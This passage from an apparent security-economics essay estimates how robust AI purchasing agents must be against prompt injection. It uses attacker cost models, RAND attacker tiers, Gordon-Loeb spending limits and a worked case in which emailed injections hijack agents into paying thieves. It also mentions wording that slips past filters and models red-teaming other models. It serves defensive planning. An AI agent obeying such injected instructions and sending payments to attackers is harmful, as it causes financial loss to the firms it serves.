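If a person reviews every payment and misses 10% of the false ones, *q* falls tenfold. That may be enough for a $1,000 stake, but a $10 million stake requires reducing *q* by several orders of magnitude. The miss rate is likely to rise with the workload. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". When many agents work in parallel, reviewing every output becomes impractical.

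Asking a reviewer for fewer approvals can give more protection. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of fraudulent payments when checking five a day but 60% when checking 200. If the five largest payments carry most of the risk, the firm should send only those for review and cap the value of the rest. It can measure the miss rate by occasionally adding a fake payment to the queue. The reviewer should check each payment against the original order and the supplier's registered account. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence, because a hijacked agent may repeat whatever the attacker told it.

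### Attackers who don't need a profit

The formula *c*/*V* doesn't apply to attackers who are willing to lose money. An owner can start from those attackers' resources instead. The research organisation RAND defines five tiers of attacker, which it first used to plan how to protect AI model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies these tiers to secret AI research methods.

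| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate |
| 4 | 100 specialists in various fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed group |
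| 5 | 1,000 leading experts | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

The third tier also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but already have access. Each tier has a matching security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to change how an organisation works, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on staff travel. Even the highest level means only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most fifth-tier attacks.

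The tiers can be converted into a required *q*. An attacker with a budget *B* can make *B*/*c* attempts. If the owner accepts a small chance *r* that one of them succeeds, then approximately:

highest allowed *q* = *rc*/*B*

Protecting an extractable value of *B*/*r* from a thief imposes the same requirement. If the owner accepts a 10% chance that the attacker succeeds, resisting a third-tier attacker is as demanding as protecting $10 million from a thief, and resisting a fourth-tier attacker is as demanding as protecting $100 million. If each attempt costs $50, the allowed success rates per attempt are one in 200,000 for the third tier and one in 2 million for the fourth.

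The conversion assumes that the attacker spends everything on tricking the model, which a capable group would rarely do. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought several other routes were feasible even for the first tier, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and tampered software.

Market prices are a poor guide to a state's costs. RAND's earlier report on model weights cites an estimate that an attack on the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has such an attack can reuse it for much less. The same would apply to a state that had built its own version of GPT-Red, so an owner who expects such an attacker should assume a very low *c*.

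### How much to spend on protection

Meeting the requirement may cost more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, derive a limit on how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let *E* be the firm's expected loss without further protection, meaning the chance of a breach times the loss it causes. In one of the two classes of cases they analyse, spending *z* reduces the expected loss to *E* × exp(−*z*/*k*), where *k* is larger if protection is more expensive. The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of loss:

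best spending = *k* ln(*E*/*k*)

This has the same form as the best budget for an attacker who pays in advance. As a share of *E*, the firm's best spending peaks at 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *E*/*k* equals *e* (about 2.72). So the firm should not spend more than 37% of its expected loss, whatever *k* is. If *E* is $100,000 and *k* is $20,000, it should spend about $32,000 and accept the remaining expected loss of $20,000.

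Gordon and Loeb showed that the 37% limit also holds for their other class. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to many more cases. But under other assumptions about how spending reduces the risk, the best amount to spend can approach the whole expected loss.

The model assumes the firm makes a single decision, cares only about its average loss, and faces attackers who don't react to its defences. Maryland Smith Research (2026) says firms can keep this static model current by updating its inputs as threats change. Updating the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem for agents, because thieves may all give up once an attack stops being profitable. Suppose spending up to $49,000 changes nothing, but spending $50,000 raises *c*/*q* above *V* and ends $100,000 of expected losses. The firm should spend the $50,000, even though it is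 half the expected loss.

A firm that considers only its own losses will also spend too little if its hijacked agent can harm others. Nagaraj and Lee find that in a group of firms whose agents can spread an attack, each firm invests too little in prevention. An agent's vendor is better placed to count everyone's losses, especially if it has to compensate its customers.

### A purchasing agent for 10,000 firms

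In this example, a vendor's purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices on behalf of 10,000 firms. Each firm gives its agent a budget of $20,000 a month. A thief develops one injection and emails it to every firm at a cost of 10 cents per firm. All the inputs in the table are assumptions. The base case uses Fable 5.1's rate against replayed Gray Swan attacks as a stand-in for this agent's *q*. The pessimistic case instead uses Fable 5.1's rate in coding, with probes, against the stronger attacker.

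| Input | Base case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen per hijacked agent | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Share the thief keeps | 40% | 80% |
| *V* per agent | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Agents that read the email before the vendor blocks it | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Development cost | $7,500 | $2,000 |
| Delivery cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| *q* | 0.1% | 12.8% |

In the base case, the thief would collect $4 million if every agent that read the email obeyed. He spends $8,500, so the highest allowed *q* is 8,500/4,000,000, or about 0.21%. At a *q* of 0.1%, two agents obey and he receives $4,000, so the attack loses money. The vendor could support the 0.21% limit with about 1,400 varied attempts if all of them failed.

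In the pessimistic case, the thief spends $3,000 and could take $160 million, so the allowed *q* falls to about one in 53,000. The agent's *q* of 12.8% is about 6,800 times that limit. At that rate, 1,280 agents obey, the thief receives about $20 million, and the firms lose $25.6 million.

The base case offers little safety, because four of the five pessimistic inputs would each make the attack profitable on their own: a higher amount stolen, more readers, a lower development cost and a higher *q*. The fifth, a higher share kept, would leave the thief just $500 short of a profit. Since the vendor can't be sure of any of these inputs, it shouldn't rely on the agent's robustness alone.

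The vendor could instead let the payment software pay only accounts that the firm's own staff have registered, and require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes an account number. A stranger could then not use an injection to send money to his own account, whatever *q* is. If each firm adds five suppliers a month and each supplier takes ten minutes of a $40-an-hour employee's time, this costs about $33 a month per firm, or $333,000 a month in total. It saves more than it costs if the chance of the pessimistic attack is above 1.3% a month. To keep the spending within Gordon and Loeb's 37%, the vendor needs that chance to be at least 3.5%.

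A dishonest registered supplier could still hide an injection in a quote and make the agent order too much, but the firm knows who the supplier is. Suppose he has a 50% chance of being caught after a failed attempt, and being caught would cost him $100,000 in lost contracts and fines. Even with the pessimistic *V* of $16,000, the allowed *q* is 76%, far above 12.8%.

That reasoning fails for a supplier who serves many of the firms. If he sends the injection to 100 of them, he can expect to take about $205,000, which is more than the penalty. The vendor therefore also needs to limit the unusual orders that all its customers together place with any one supplier. No firm could enforce that limit alone, because it can't see the other firms' orders.

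### When to redo the estimate

A successful attack that costs less than expected is the clearest sign of an error. If the vendor assumed a development cost of $7,500 and a bounty hunter claims a $1,000 reward within a week, *D* was too high. Many carefully tailored attempts on an agent that supposedly isn't worth attacking also suggest an error. The attackers may know of a way to extract more money, have found a better attack, or not care about profit.

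A drop in blocked injections can also be a bad sign. If a filter starts blocking fewer while email volume stays the same, attackers may have lost interest or found wording that the filter misses. The vendor can find out which by having people read a random sample of the messages that got through.

The owner should redo the estimate before raising a limit, adding a tool or connecting the agent to a new source of text. When the model changes, the owner should run new tests on it and on any older model that answers some of the requests sent to the new one. A vendor whose customer base grows tenfold should also redo the estimate, even if nothing else has changed, because the same injection now reaches ten times as many agents.

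Whenever a stronger model becomes available, the owner should also repeat the tests with that model as the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks in 70% of scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, but in only 31% when Gemini 4 Argon was, with 150 tries in both cases. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in every scenario against three weaker Gemini models, but not against a copy of itself.

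Even if none of these events occurs, the falling price of an attempt sets a deadline. If that price falls 13-fold each year, the allowed *q* for an attack whose only cost is computing halves about every three months.
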